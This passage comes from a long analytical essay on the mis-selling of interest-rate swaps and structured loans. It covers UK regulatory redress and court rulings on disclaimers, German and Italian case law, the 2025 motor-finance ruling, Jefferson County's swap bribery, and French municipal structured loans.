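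He also argued that a customer's expertise did not excuse a bank's misconduct. If a bank unreasonably insisted on a hedge that outlasted the loan, it broke the rules however well the customer understood the product. The test was also lopsided, because a bank could try to prove that a small customer was knowledgeable, but a larger customer could not try to prove that it wasn't. According to Freedman, banks excluded only 291 customers this way, so nearly all the exclusions depended on the size of the business or its hedges, not on evidence of what the customer knew.

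The FCA admitted failings in the procedures, record keeping and openness of its predecessor, the FSA, but defended the FSA's decision not to demand a scheme for everyone. By law, the FSA had to provide an "appropriate" degree of protection, taking account of customers' differing experience and their responsibility for their own choices. It had wanted to get money quickly to the businesses in most danger, and the banks might have refused any scheme if it had insisted on including everyone. The FCA said it could not now judge whether it would have been wise for the FSA to threaten to walk away.

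### The High Court ruling

A group of MPs and peers, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Fair Banking, asked the High Court to overturn the FCA's decision to take no further action for the excluded customers. Its lawyers argued that the regulator could not rationally spend £8.6 million on an independent report and then reject its main criticism simply because it disagreed. They also said the FCA should have consulted those affected before deciding. The judge, Freedman, dismissed both claims on 7 March 2025.

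The court had to decide only whether the FCA's 2021 decision was rational, not whether Swift or the FCA was right. It was too late to challenge the 2012 agreement, and an attempt to do so in 2013 had failed. Freedman held that a public body may reject an independent reviewer's reasonable findings if it has reasonable grounds of its own. He was wary of the FCA's case because it was defending its predecessor, and he noted the risk of unconscious bias. The records were thin, and in February 2021 a member of the FCA's risk and compliance staff had looked for an analysis of why the test was needed, found none, and written that there should have been no such test.

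Even so, the judge found the FCA's position reasonable. Businesses were failing in 2012, some of the banks insisted on a limit, and the FSA feared that if it left the negotiations it would have to return in a weaker position. Other financial rules used size as a rough guide to who needs protection. By 2021, proving what a salesman had said up to two decades earlier would have been harder still. The judge was less impressed by the FCA's suggestion that its agreement with the banks might prevent further claims. He also held that it was not conspicuously unfair for the FCA to decide without asking the excluded customers again, because it already knew what they thought.

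Swift's criticism remains one reasonable view after the ruling. The judge noted that there was no evidence of what would have happened if the FSA had held out for a wider scheme. That lack of evidence helped the FCA, though it exists partly because the FSA conceded the point overnight. The regulator did secure a great deal for the customers inside the scheme, but nobody can now show that it had to exclude the others to do so.

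The FCA estimated that banks had mis-sold between 11% and 33% of the hedges bought by the excluded customers, whose uncompensated losses could be anywhere from £200 million to £3 billion. Only 12% to 15% of these customers complained to their banks, which upheld about one complaint in nine, at a cost of £20 million. Excluded customers also brought 193 legal claims, 63% of which ended in a payment, usually through a settlement. These payments and other benefits came to about £278 million. Customers did much worse in the swap cases that went to judgment, where the banks won 12 of 14.

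## When did signed disclaimers defeat clients in court, and when did they fail?

Banks won most of the swap cases that reached judgment, although reviewers were finding fault with most of the sales they examined. The reviewers asked whether a bank had followed the regulator's rules, but a judge first had to decide whether the bank owed the client a duty that the client could enforce, and the signed documents often settled that question. Crestsign lost its case this way, although the judge believed its account of most of the disputed facts.

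### The Crestsign sale

Tim Kerr decided *Crestsign Limited v National Westminster Bank Plc* in the High Court in 2014. Crestsign owned three commercial properties and owed Northern Rock about £3.3 million. Its managing director, Ian Parker, was 54 and planned to run the company for about ten more years, then sell the properties, repay the debt and retire. In early 2008 he looked for a new lender. He was in a hurry because Northern Rock would waive an early-repayment penalty of about £60,000 only if he completed the refinancing by 6 June. NatWest approved a five-year loan on condition that Crestsign also took out a hedge with RBS, its sister bank.

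Nathan Gillard, who sold hedges for RBS, telephoned Mr Parker on 21 May. Mr Parker described himself as "particularly stupid" about such products, and Mr Gillard replied that nobody without experience was expected to understand them. A week later they met at the Parkers' home for less than an hour. Mr Parker wanted a variable rate because he thought a recession would bring rates down. Mr Gillard argued that rates would rise, and Mr Parker offered him a bet on it. Mr Gillard did not mention that RBS had published a forecast two months earlier that base rate would fall from 5.25 to 4.5 per cent by early 2009.

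On 30 May Mr Gillard emailed four proposals. Two were for five years, and he knew Mr Parker would reject them. The other two were for ten years, twice as long as the loan, and offered a small discount on base rate for the first two years. None of the four was a simple cap. Mr Parker liked the discount, which he valued at £35,000, and chose a version of the ten-year deal. From the third year Crestsign would pay 5.65 per cent on £3.5 million and receive base rate. RBS could cancel the swap during the last four and a half years, so Crestsign might lose its protection just as rates rose. Mr Gillard estimated the banks would earn £70,000.

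Mr Parker left the meeting believing that he had a single ten-year arrangement and that leaving it early would cost about as much as leaving Northern Rock. On 4 June Mr Gillard telephoned while Mr Parker was parking his car, and they spoke briefly. Mr Parker asked what "paying interest on debt you do not have" meant, then worked out a correct example: if he repaid the loan in the seventh year, when the swap rate was 5.5 per cent and market rates were 4.5 per cent, he would have to pay the difference. Mr Gillard agreed and moved on to discuss reducing the "profile", a word Mr Parker did not know. The judge found that Mr Parker had dimly understood the point for a moment and then lost sight of it. An email that evening stated plainly that the bank had committed itself to lend for only five years. Mr Parker signed the bank's terms of business the next day.

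The base rate fell to 0.5 per cent by March 2009. From June 2010 Crestsign owed RBS 5.15 per cent on £3.5 million, about £180,000 a year, on top of its loan interest. Mr Parker tried to move to another lender in 2011, but a break cost of about £600,000 prevented him.

### Why the paperwork won

In English law, a person who gives careless advice can be liable even without a contract if they take responsibility for the advice and the other person reasonably relies on it. Judge Kerr found that Mr Gillard had given advice by choosing what to present in a way that steered Mr Parker towards a swap. Without the paperwork, the bank would have owed Crestsign a duty of care and would have broken it. The judge thought that even a non-expert who had fully understood the swap in 2008 would have seen that it was very unwise. Crestsign risked high payments for years and might be unable to renew its loan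 or afford to leave the swap.

The result then depended on how the judge classified the bank's disclaimers. An exclusion clause protects a bank from the consequences of breaking a duty, and under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 it works only if it is reasonable. With a basis clause, the parties agree that the bank is not acting as an adviser, so no duty arises and the judge does not ask whether the clause is reasonable. An earlier judge had suggested asking whether the clause tries to rewrite history, as when a car dealer calls a car perfect and then has the buyer agree that nobody said so.

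Mr Parker received a risk paper on 30 May and two sets of terms on 4 June, under which Crestsign accepted that it would evaluate the deal for itself and not rely on the bank for advice. Judge Kerr held that these were basis clauses, because the wording was clear and Mr Parker knew that the bank meant it to have legal effect. The salesman, Mr Gillard, had in effect recommended a product while warning that the bank took no responsibility for the recommendation. If the judge had treated these clauses as exclusion clauses, he would have found them unreasonable, because the products were complex, Mr Gillard had used a hard sell, and Crestsign could not readily get independent advice.

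The classification is open to doubt. Judge Kerr himself found that the salesman had already given advice at a meeting two days before the risk paper reached Mr Parker, which makes the paper look rather like the car dealer's clause. He answered that the line between information and advice is hard to draw, even for a salesman, and that the parties may sensibly settle the matter in writing.

Crestsign also argued that the bank had explained the swap badly. The judge held that Mr Gillard had to describe accurately the products he chose to sell, correct any obvious misunderstanding that Mr Parker revealed, and answer reasonable questions. He did not have to describe a cap or make sure that Mr Parker understood. The weakest part of the bank's case was its warning that break costs could be "substantial", which gave no figure. The judge considered this "anxiously" and decided that the warning was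 just enough. Mr Parker never asked whether the bank meant tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. If he had, Mr Gillard would have had to tell him.

A client who thinks he already knows roughly what leaving will cost has little reason to ask. The regulator's standard avoided this problem by requiring the bank to explain break costs without being asked. Judge Kerr recognised that this sale had the faults the FSA had listed in 2012, but he did not think it was the court's job to act as a regulator. He described the advice as "negligent but not actionable".

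### Agreeing to something untrue

Judge Kerr would also have decided for the bank on the basis of contractual estoppel. An estoppel prevents someone from denying something they have led another person to accept. Under the older form of the rule, a bank that relied on a client's written statement had to show that it had believed the statement. A bank whose salesman had spent a week recommending swaps would struggle to show that it believed the client was not relying on his advice. Under contractual estoppel, if the parties agree in a contract to treat something as true, neither can later deny it, even if both knew it was false when they signed.

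In the Court of Appeal's decision in *Peekay v Australia and New Zealand Banking Group* (2006), Lord Justice Moore-Bick wrote that parties may agree that a certain state of affairs forms the basis of their contract "whether it be the case or not". A bank employee had described an investment linked to Russian government bonds to Peekay's director, who thought his company would have an interest in the bonds themselves. The final papers described a different product. He signed them without reading them properly, along with a statement that he understood the transaction. Peekay lost nearly all the money it had invested when Russia defaulted in 1998. The trial judge awarded damages, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision.

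Springwell, a company that invested a Greek shipping family's money, lost far more in the same default. A salesman at Chase had regularly given it opinions and recommendations on emerging-market debt. The trial judge, Mrs Justice Gloster, held in 2008 that giving such advice is part of a salesman's everyday work and that a client's reliance on it does not by itself create a duty of care. Springwell had also signed terms accepting that it made its own decisions. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2010 and confirmed that parties can agree to be bound by a statement about their dealings even if it is untrue.

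Judge Moulder applied the same reasoning about salesmen in the High Court's *Thornbridge Ltd v Barclays Bank Plc* (2015), another swap case. The Barclays salesman's emails described him as a "Corporate Risk Advisor", and when the client, James Harrison, chose the simplest product, the salesman said he had been going to suggest it anyway. The judge treated this as selling rather than advising. The evidence favoured the bank much more than in Crestsign. The salesman described a cap and a collar as well as a swap, gave a worked example of break costs, and did not sound pushy on the recordings. Mr Harrison, who with his wife was worth an estimated £87 million, asked good questions and chose a five-year swap although longer ones had lower rates. On this evidence, it is fairly easy to believe that he made his own decision.

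The main argument for contractual estoppel is certainty. If a written agreement settles whether the bank was advising, the parties don't need to argue over half-remembered conversations. In Crestsign, no notes of the meeting survived, and the bank's witnesses filled their statements with what they "would have" said six years earlier. Contractual estoppel also lets firms divide the work as they like, so a company with its own treasury staff doesn't have to pay for a bank's advice. Courts are reluctant to rewrite such bargains between large businesses, which usually know their own interests best.

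These reasons are much weaker when the client is a family company. The judge who developed the test about rewriting history was writing about commercial parties of equal bargaining power, but RBS had classed Crestsign as a retail client. Mr Parker did not negotiate the disclaimer, which was part of the bank's standard terms. Freedom of contract justifies holding people to their promises, but "I am not relying on your advice" describes a fact, and the bank was in a good position to know whether it was true. Contractual estoppel lets a bank use the signed disclaimer to deny that a client trusted it, even when that trust won it the sale. Banks could also have got much of the certainty they wanted by recording meetings and training salesmen to present every product evenly.

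In 2018 the Court of Appeal limited the doctrine in *First Tower Trustees v CDS*, a dispute over asbestos in a warehouse. It held that a non-reliance clause can protect someone from liability for a false statement only if the clause is reasonable. Judge Kerr had thought this test did not apply to basis clauses. The ruling helps a client whom a salesman has misled. It would probably have helped Crestsign less, because Judge Kerr found that the bank gave accurate information but bad advice.

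### Why companies could not use the regulator's rules

The regulator's conduct rules required much of what Crestsign sought under the common law, including fair disclosure and, in an advised sale, a suitable recommendation. But under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, only a "private person" can sue over a breach of those rules. That generally excludes a trading company, so Crestsign had to sue in negligence.

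Lawyers for swap customers tried to avoid the limit by arguing that a bank's ordinary duty of care included the same requirements as the rules. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Green and Rowley v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2013), holding that the bank had no common-law duty to take reasonable care that the customers understood the risks of their swap. A different ruling would have let companies use negligence claims to enforce rules that the legislation did not let them enforce directly. Judge Kerr accepted that the rules could help a court decide how a careful adviser should behave, but this did not help Crestsign because the disclaimers had removed the duty to advise carefully.

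### The German approach

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, took a very different view in a case brought by Ille, a manufacturer to which Deutsche Bank had recommended a complex swap. On a notional amount of €2 million, the bank would pay Ille a fixed 3 per cent for five years. Ille would pay 1.5 per cent in the first year, and then a rate that depended on the gap between ten-year and two-year interest rates. If the gap fell below a set level, the formula added three times the shortfall to Ille's previous rate, so a few bad periods in a row could push the rate very high. Ille's rate could not go below zero, which limited the bank's loss, but Ille's loss had no limit. The gap narrowed, and in 2007 Ille paid more than half a million euros to end the swap.

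The bank had told Ille that its loss was theoretically unlimited, and the lower courts thought this was enough. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed on 22 March 2011. It held that, for a product this complex, the bank had to give the client essentially the same knowledge of the risk as it had. The bank also had to make clear that an unlimited loss was more than a theoretical possibility and could ruin the client. One of Ille's representatives had a degree in economics, but the court did not accept that this showed she understood the risks of this particular swap.

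Deutsche Bank lost because it had not disclosed the swap's initial negative value of about €80,000. The court accepted that a bank does not normally have to reveal its profit, since customers know that banks aim to make one. But Deutsche Bank was advising Ille on a bet in which it took the other side, and it had deliberately set the terms in its own favour, so it had to disclose this conflict of interest. The court awarded Ille about €540,000.

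A German bank that discusses an investment with a customer usually makes a contract to advise, even if nobody mentions one. The bank therefore has a duty from the start, whereas Crestsign had to prove that its bank had assumed one despite written terms to the contrary.

The German remedy can be criticised as too generous. Ille received almost seven times the amount that the bank had concealed, and most of its loss came from movements in interest rates after the sale. The court presumed that a properly informed client would have refused the swap, but a company willing to accept an unlimited loss might well not have been put off by €80,000. Still, Ille would have learned from that figure, as it could not from a general risk warning, that the swap already had a negative market value to it of 4 per cent of the notional. It would then at least have had a reason to ask why its own adviser was offering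 the swap.

Under later rulings, the duty to disclose this value did not depend on the product's complexity. In January 2015 the court held that a bank which recommends another bank's swap need not disclose the initial value, because it is not the client's counterparty. In April 2015 it held that a bank which advises on its own swap must disclose the existence and amount of the value, even if the swap is simple. It made an exception for a swap that hedges a matching loan from the same bank, since the client is in effect turning a floating-rate loan into a fixed-rate one. In March 2016 it ruled that, for the swap and loan to match, the notional must not exceed the loan and the swap must not outlast it, among other conditions.

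Under these rules, the garden centre's directors would probably not have learned of the £58,000 margin in their swap, because the swap matched a ten-year loan from the same bank. Crestsign's ten-year swap accompanied a five-year loan, so the exception would not have applied and the bank would have had to disclose its margin. German law requires disclosure where a British client most needed a warning, but not for many ordinary hedges.

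### The motor-finance ruling of 2025

British law gives individual borrowers another way to challenge a deal despite a signed disclosure. Marcus Johnson bought his first car in 2017, a second-hand Suzuki priced at £6,500, according to Macfarlanes' *The Supreme Court's ruling on the Johnson car finance case*. The dealer arranged the finance with the lender FirstRand, which paid the dealer £1,650.95 in commission, according to Moonstone's *FirstRand welcomes core ruling in UK commissions case*. The law firm Sprintlaw says Mr Johnson had signed a "Suitability Document" which mentioned that the dealer might receive commission.

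Two other sets of customers had brought similar claims. According to Sprintlaw, the Hopcrafts received no disclosure of the commission, while Mr Wrench's lender mentioned only in its standard terms that one might be paid. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled for all of them. In the view of Gough Square Chambers (2025), the court's reasoning could have made every such intermediary a fiduciary, someone who owes a client undivided loyalty.

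On 1 August 2025, the UK Supreme Court reversed most of this in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited*. The judges held that a car dealer who arranges finance owes the customer no fiduciary duty, because customer, dealer and lender are each plainly pursuing their own interests. Offering to find the best deal does not commit the dealer to giving up his own profit. The claims of bribery and secret profit therefore failed, even where the customer had known nothing about the commission.

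Mr Johnson still won, because he also had a claim under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. His was the only such claim left for the Supreme Court to decide. The commission was a quarter of the sum he borrowed and 55 per cent of the total charge for credit, which the judges considered a powerful sign of unfairness. The documents also gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing the product that best met his needs from a panel of lenders, when FirstRand had a right of first refusal on the dealer's customers.

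The judges counted Mr Johnson's failure to read any of the documents against him, but not heavily, because he was commercially unsophisticated and the relevant statements were not prominent. They also doubted how far a lender could reasonably expect such a customer to read and understand the detail. They awarded him the commission with interest. In Miss L'Estrange's case, by contrast, it did not matter whether she had read the form. The document Mr Johnson signed helped him, because it contained the misleading statement about the panel.

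The judges said that failing to disclose a commission would not necessarily be unfair on its own, and that the test depends heavily on the facts. Rutter, Bannister and McWhirter (2025), in *Supreme Court delivers its verdict on motor finance commissions*, called the judgment a decisive win for lenders apart from Mr Johnson's claim. Section 140A would not have helped Crestsign, because it protects individuals and some small partnerships but not companies.

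The FCA based an industry-wide redress scheme on the ruling and finalised it on 30 March 2026. The scheme covers agreements made between April 2007 and November 2024. According to Mondaq's *Motor Finance Redress*, it presumes that a relationship was unfair if the lender did not adequately disclose any of three things: a commission that the dealer could increase by raising the customer's interest rate, a commission of at least 39 per cent of the cost of credit and 10 per cent of the loan, or an exclusive tie or right of first refusal. There are exceptions, including one for small commissions. The FCA estimated that 12.1 million agreements would qualify and that lenders would pay £7.5 billion. City AM's *FCA slashes banks' motor finance payouts as redress scheme finalised* put the average payment at £830 and reported that banks had accused the regulator of misreading the Supreme Court.

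Fixed thresholds are cruder than the court's weighing of individual facts, as the lenders argue, but the courts could not hold 12 million trials. Lenders would also find it expensive to prove what each customer read in 2009.

By late November 2026 lenders still did not have to pay under the scheme. The finance arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole had challenged it, as had the campaign group Consumer Voice. Wraight (2026) reported in *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* that the Upper Tribunal had suspended parts of the scheme on 2 July. The tribunal will hear the case between 16 February and 3 March 2027. While preparing its defence, the FCA found that it had misclassified some of the loans behind its compensation formula. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) put the likely effect at less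 than £10 per agreement on average. If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027. If the tribunal strikes it down, lenders will have to deal with complaints individually.

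## Why did cities and counties with finance staff sign harmful deals?

The UK Supreme Court made some allowance for Mr Johnson's commercial inexperience. Cities and counties have a weaker claim to this, because most employ finance staff and can pay for advice. Jefferson County, Alabama, had swap, financial and legal advisers when it signed a $1.1 billion swap with JPMorgan in 2003, and it was bankrupt eight years later.

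### Jefferson County

In the 1990s the county agreed with the US government to renovate its sewers. It paid for the work with bonds, according to a complaint that the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2009), filed against two former JPMorgan bankers. Between 2001 and 2003 the county's commissioners approved more than $3 billion of bonds, along with 18 swaps that had a total notional of $5.6 billion. On its two largest swaps of 2003, the county paid JPMorgan a fixed rate and received a floating one. The bond documents described the floating payments as an approximation of what the county would owe its bondholders.

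Many of the bonds were auction-rate bonds, whose interest rate changes at regular auctions according to what investors will accept. In early 2008 bidders withdrew from these auctions across the United States. The county's interest bill jumped, but JPMorgan's payments followed a market index and did not keep up, an example of basis risk. According to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan settlement with SEC worth over $700M*, JPMorgan cancelled the swaps in March 2009 and claimed more than $647 million in break costs. The county defaulted on its sewer debt and filed for bankruptcy in November 2011.

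The SEC alleged that the two bankers, Charles LeCroy and Douglas MacFaddin, won the business by arranging more than $8.2 million of payments to local firms whose owners or staff were friends of county commissioners. Larry Langford, the commission's president, signed JPMorgan's confirmation of the $1.1 billion swap in March 2003. The confirmation listed $465,000 of fees for the county's advisers but left out $4.4 million that JPMorgan had agreed to pay two rival firms. One of those firms then paid a company run by Langford's friend William Blount. MacFaddin set out the $4.4 million in a separate letter to Langford alone, who signed that too.

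When the next swap closed in July 2003, a JPMorgan colleague read LeCroy the advisers' fees over the phone and asked whether there were any others. He said no. Two hours later he told her that he and Langford had just confirmed a $2.6 million payment to Blount's company. JPMorgan recovered such payments by charging the county a higher rate on the swaps. Other commissioners had voted for the deal without knowing that Blount's company was involved.

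The signature on the July swap did little to protect the county because the person who knew most about the deal was hiding its cost. The payments also kept rival dealers from bidding. In one recorded call, LeCroy said he had persuaded Langford to cancel a meeting with Bank of America.

JPMorgan settled in November 2009 without admitting or denying the charges. It paid a $25 million penalty and $50 million to the county, and gave up the $647 million it had claimed in break costs (SEC, 2009). The penalty also went to the county, in February 2011. A week before the settlement, a court convicted Langford on 60 counts of bribery, fraud and tax evasion. The two bankers did not settle at that point, and MacFaddin intended to contest the charges.

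Bribery won JPMorgan the business and made the swaps more expensive than they should have been, but it did not cause most of the damage. The payments were less than 0.2% of the $5 billion of bonds and swaps involved. The Bond Buyer's *SEC Approves Plan to Let Jefferson Co. Get $25M* reported the SEC's conclusion that the payments had harmed the county through inflated swap rates, while bondholders had lost money mainly because the markets for auction-rate and variable-rate debt failed. The hedge would have broken down in 2008 even if every banker and commissioner had been honest.

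### French structured loans

Similar problems were much more widespread in France, and researchers have explained them without citing bribery. From about 2000, French towns, counties and hospitals took out structured loans. The interest rate on these loans starts low, usually with a guarantee of two to seven years, and then follows a formula based on a financial index such as an exchange rate.

Pérignon and Vallée (2015), in *The Political Economy of Financial Innovation*, work through a loan of €80 million that the county of Rhône took out in 2006. Until 2013 the county paid 1.75 per cent. From 2014 to 2031 the rate would be

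$$1.75\% + \max\left(\frac{1.40}{X} - 1,\ 0\right)$$

where *X* is the number of Swiss francs that one euro buys. If a euro bought 1.40 francs or more, as it comfortably did in 2006, the county would go on paying 1.75 per cent. At 1.20 francs the formula gives 18.4 per cent, and at one franc it gives 41.75 per cent. The loan had no ceiling. In October 2015 the rate stood at about 31 per cent.

An ordinary loan would have cost 4.5 per cent in 2006, so the structured loan saved the county 2.75 percentage points. If the debt stayed at €80 million, the saving was €2.2 million a year, or €17.6 million over the eight years at the low rate. A single year at 31 per cent would cost €21.2 million more than the ordinary loan.

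The early saving was payment for taking on a risk. Rhône had in effect sold the bank a series of options, promising to pay if the franc rose past a set level, and the bank paid for them by cutting the interest rate. The garden centre did much the same when it gave its bank a floor in exchange for a cap, but it had a floating-rate loan to protect, whereas a French county's income has no particular link to the Swiss franc. Practitioners told Pérignon and Vallée that the banks' markup on such loans was about 5% of the sum borrowed, which would be €4 million here.

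French budget rules made the loans more attractive. Local governments may borrow to invest but not to cover their running costs. Interest counts as a running cost, so a low opening rate left more money for other running costs without a tax rise. Councils did not have to tell the public which loans were structured, and their accounts recorded only the interest paid each year. A loan could lose much of its market value without anyone outside the finance department noticing. Banks also did not ask for collateral, so growing losses did not visibly drain cash.

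A later draft, *The Political Economy of Financial Innovation* (Pérignon and Vallée, 2016), uses two sets of confidential records to study who took these loans. The first, from a consulting firm, lists all the debts of 293 large local governments at the end of 2007. About 72% of them had structured loans, which made up a fifth of all their debt. The newspaper *Libération* published the second set, leaked from Dexia, the bank that dominated this market. These records cover €23.7 billion of structured loans to 2,741 public bodies between 2000 and 2009.

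By the end of 2009, 92% of the Dexia loans had a negative market value for the borrower, and the total loss was about €4 billion. The loss grew as the Swiss franc rose. The city of Lyon later paid €425 million to get out of loans with a face value of €217 million.

### Who took the loans, and when

Pérignon and Vallée argue that politicians used structured loans to help them stay in office. A mayor with a tight budget and an election ahead gains most from a low opening rate, and the rate may not rise until someone else is mayor. They found that the most indebted quarter of the large local governments were more than twice as likely to have structured loans as the least indebted quarter.

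Bad management might cause both heavy debt and bad loans. Researchers therefore looked at floods, which damage roads and buildings however well a municipality is managed. Flooded municipalities had more debt, and the additional debt was associated with greater use of structured loans.

Municipalities with closely fought elections were also more likely to use the loans. Among municipalities with more than 9,000 inhabitants, 56% used them, and those where no party had held power for more than 12 years were 8% more likely to do so than political strongholds.

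The evidence on timing is the most persuasive. French municipalities and counties held elections in March 2008. Regions voted in other years, and public hospitals and social housing bodies hold no elections, but they borrowed from the same departments of the same banks. Compared with these other borrowers, municipalities and counties were 10% more likely to take a structured loan in the months before the election than in the months after. The market was shrinking fast by then, but for both groups.

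The evidence that the loans helped politicians win is weaker. A plain comparison showed no link between structured loans and re-election. Pérignon and Vallée found one only when they used each town's distance from the nearest Dexia branch to separate the effect of the loans from other differences between the towns that took them and those that didn't. By this method, structured loans raised the chance that the same party stayed in power in 2008 and lowered local taxes. However, Dexia's branches were mostly in regional capitals, and towns far from a regional capital may vote differently for reasons unrelated to the loans. Controls for population and debt can remove only some of those differences.

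Hedging and a lack of ordinary credit explain the deals less well. Local revenues hardly moved with the indices in the loan formulas, so the loans were not a hedge. Of the 293 large governments, 106 had taken an ordinary loan and added the risky part as a separate swap, so they could borrow normally.

### Did the officials understand the loans?

Many officials said afterwards that they had not understood the deals. In Saint-Étienne, the rate on one large loan rose from 4 to 24 per cent in 2010. The deputy mayor who originally agreed to some of the city's structured loans told a parliamentary committee that he could not read the information he received, because he was not a financial expert.

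Some warnings were hard to miss. Pérignon and Vallée reproduce a diagram from one contract, signed by both lender and borrower, that plots the interest rate against the dollar-franc exchange rate. It shows that the borrower could pay more than 30 per cent a year on a 20-year loan.

They also tested the officials' claim statistically. Among municipalities of similar size, mayors from professions that require more education, such as senior civil servants, lawyers and engineers, were more likely to have taken structured loans, especially the riskiest ones. Large cities, which can afford specialists, used them more than small towns did. If banks had mainly been exploiting ignorance, one would expect the opposite.

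This conclusion appeared in the abstract of the 2015 draft, where the officials' claim was described as hard to reconcile with the evidence. The 2016 draft still contained a detailed argument for it, but the abstract no longer mentioned it, and neither does the abstract of the published version (Pérignon and Vallée 2017, *The Review of Financial Studies*). The conclusion deserves less prominence than it first had, because the test measures education, not understanding. An engineer may know no more than a shopkeeper about the price of a currency option, and may be more likely to believe he understands it. In the Ille case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice likewise did not treat an economics degree as proof of understanding. Banks may also have approached large cities first, because larger loans earned them more.

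Some officials seem to have copied each other. A local government was 8% more likely to take a structured loan if a neighbour had taken one in the previous quarter. Pérignon and Vallée suggest that politicians may have wanted others to be in the same position if the loans went wrong, or thought a bailout more likely if many towns were in trouble. Officials who didn't fully understand the loans may also have been reassured that the next town had signed one.

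US evidence gives some support to the idea that a little expertise can be dangerous. Whitaker (2014), in *Financial Innovations and Issuer Sophistication in Municipal Securities Markets*, studied 21 new features of US local government debt. The 600 biggest issuers used them for a larger share of their new borrowing than some 40,000 smaller ones. Relative to annual spending, though, mid-sized governments used them more than the most or least sophisticated ones. A mid-sized city may have enough expertise to arrange a complex deal but not enough to judge its price.

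Officials most likely signed because they understood the part of the loan that mattered to them, which was that payments would be low until the next election and might rise later. A mayor could see this without mathematics, but it took a specialist to estimate the chance of a 31 per cent rate or judge whether 2.75 points a year was fair compensation for that risk. A mayor could therefore choose the loan deliberately for its low payments and still be badly wrong about its probable cost.

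### When the signer does not pay

Mr Parker signed for his own family's company, so a better explanation of the swap would have helped the person who stood to lose. A mayor signs on behalf of residents, and they stand to lose. A clearer explanation would help him understand the loan but would not remove the temptation to sign, and might strengthen it by showing him exactly how many years of low payments he could count on. Residents can therefore be left unprotected even when the mayor understands the loan. In France they had little chance of protecting themselves, because nobody had to tell them about it.

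If Pérignon and Vallée are right that the loans held taxes down for a while, residents did get some benefit from them. But someone who moved to a town in 2014 inherited its loans without having benefited from the lower taxes.

Part of the later cost was lost investment. Fajeau, Ligonnière and Mayol (2025), in *Financial Innovation And Local Governments Investment*, followed 35,000 French municipalities from 2000 to 2018, also using distance to isolate the effect of structured loans. Before the crisis, which they date from 2010, the loans made no difference to investment, so there is little sign that the early savings went into schools or roads. Afterwards, the municipalities that had taken the loans cut investment sharply and funded more of what remained from their own income instead of borrowing.

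Taxpayers elsewhere paid too. From 2014 a state fund covered up to half of what a local government owed for leaving its loans. It had helped more than 600 of them by 2016, and a new tax on banks met half of its cost. Fajeau, Ligonnière and Mayol (2022), in *The toxic loan support fund*, found that the best predictor of help was a measure of the loan's excess cost that courts had used when ruling for municipalities, followed by the town's own financial position. They read this as a strategy by the state to limit lawsuits. Lawsuits were a risk to the state because it had taken over Dexia during the financial crisis, and borrowers had challenged 446 Dexia loans in court before 2014.

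Because officials sign the deals and residents pay for them, banks can also compete by pleasing officials. In Jefferson County, JPMorgan's bankers paid officials' friends, but a bank can please a politician lawfully. Delatte, Matray and Pinardon-Touati (2019), in *Political Quid Pro Quo In Financial Markets*, used French credit records for 2007 to 2017 and found that banks lent between 9% and 14% more to private borrowers in years when a powerful local politician faced a contested election. They interpret the extra lending as a favour that banks exchange for access to business that politicians control. If so, a bank may win a town's business for reasons unrelated to the terms it offers residents.

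Pérignon and Vallée propose that local governments publish their structured loans and record the loans' market value in the accounts, so that voters can see a loss while the person who signed is still in office. They would not ban the loans. Publication would weaken the incentive to hide costs, although few voters read municipal accounts and they would get the information mainly from journalists and political opponents. The United States put extra duties on dealers who sell to municipalities. Italy banned most new municipal derivatives in 2013, and its highest civil court later ruled on the contracts that towns had already signed.

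### The Italian ruling

The Italian town of Cattolica signed three interest-rate swaps with the bank BNL in 2003 and 2004. On 12 May 2020 the full bench of the Italian Supreme Court ruled for the town. The court held that, before the ban on such deals, a municipality could validly sign a swap only if the contract specified the swap's market value, its hidden costs, and probable scenarios for how it might turn out (judgment reproduced in Galasso, 2020, *La decisione delle Sezioni Unite in materia di contratti derivati*).

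The judges thought that market value alone was a poor measure of the size of the risk, so a bank also had to show how likely the various results were. For Rhône's loan, this might have meant estimating the chance that the rate would pass 10 or 20 per cent. The diagram in the French contract showed what the borrower would pay at each exchange rate but not how likely each rate was. The Italian court's reason for requiring these disclosures, unlike the German court's in the Ille case, was specific to public money. Public accounting rules require a town's spending commitments to be certain, and a gamble on interest rates is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

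The ruling also addresses the gap between those who sign a swap and those who pay for it. The elected council must approve a swap if the bank pays the town a lump sum at the start, or if the swap replaces or substantially changes the town's existing loans. Without that approval, the contract is void. In Cattolica the council had set only general guidelines. A council includes the mayor's opponents, who have good reason to ask what happens after the low payments end. But the councillors who support the mayor usually face the same election, which limits the protection. Jefferson County's commissioners voted on their deals, but this offered no protection while one of them kept the payments secret.

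Danusso (2020), in *Derivati la sentenza della Cassazione 8770 del 2020*, objected that the court required scenarios without saying which ones a bank should use or by what criteria, whether the market value meant a figure or a formula, or what counted as a hidden cost. The lack of criteria matters because the probabilities come from a model, which the bank usually supplies. In 2006 a bank could have honestly reported that a 31 per cent rate was very unlikely, and seeing that figure might have reassured its client. The ruling would still have improved on what French towns received, because it would have forced the bank to show what it was charging.

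### Venice in the English courts

Many Italian towns had signed swaps under English law, so the dispute moved to the English courts. An English court applies the town's own national law to decide whether the town had the power to make the contract. If it had no such power, the contract is void, which protects residents whether or not the official who signed it understood the terms.

The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Banca Intesa Sanpaolo S.p.A. & Anr -v- Comune di Venezia* (2023). In 2002 Venice had issued a floating-rate bond and hedged it with a collar from the American bank Bear Stearns. In 2007 the city extended the bond from 2022 to 2037 to free money in its budget. The old collar no longer matched the bond, and Bear Stearns would not change it. Two other banks, Intesa and Dexia, took over the collar and paid Bear Stearns about €8.1 million, its value to Bear Stearns at the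 time. They recovered this money through the terms of a new collar that ran until 2037 and matched the extended bond.

Interest rates collapsed the next year. Venice kept paying for more than a decade, then sued the banks in Italy in 2019 for bad advice. After the Cattolica ruling, the city argued in London that the new swaps had been void from the start. The High Court agreed in October 2022, holding that the swaps were speculative and a form of borrowing that the Italian constitution forbids.

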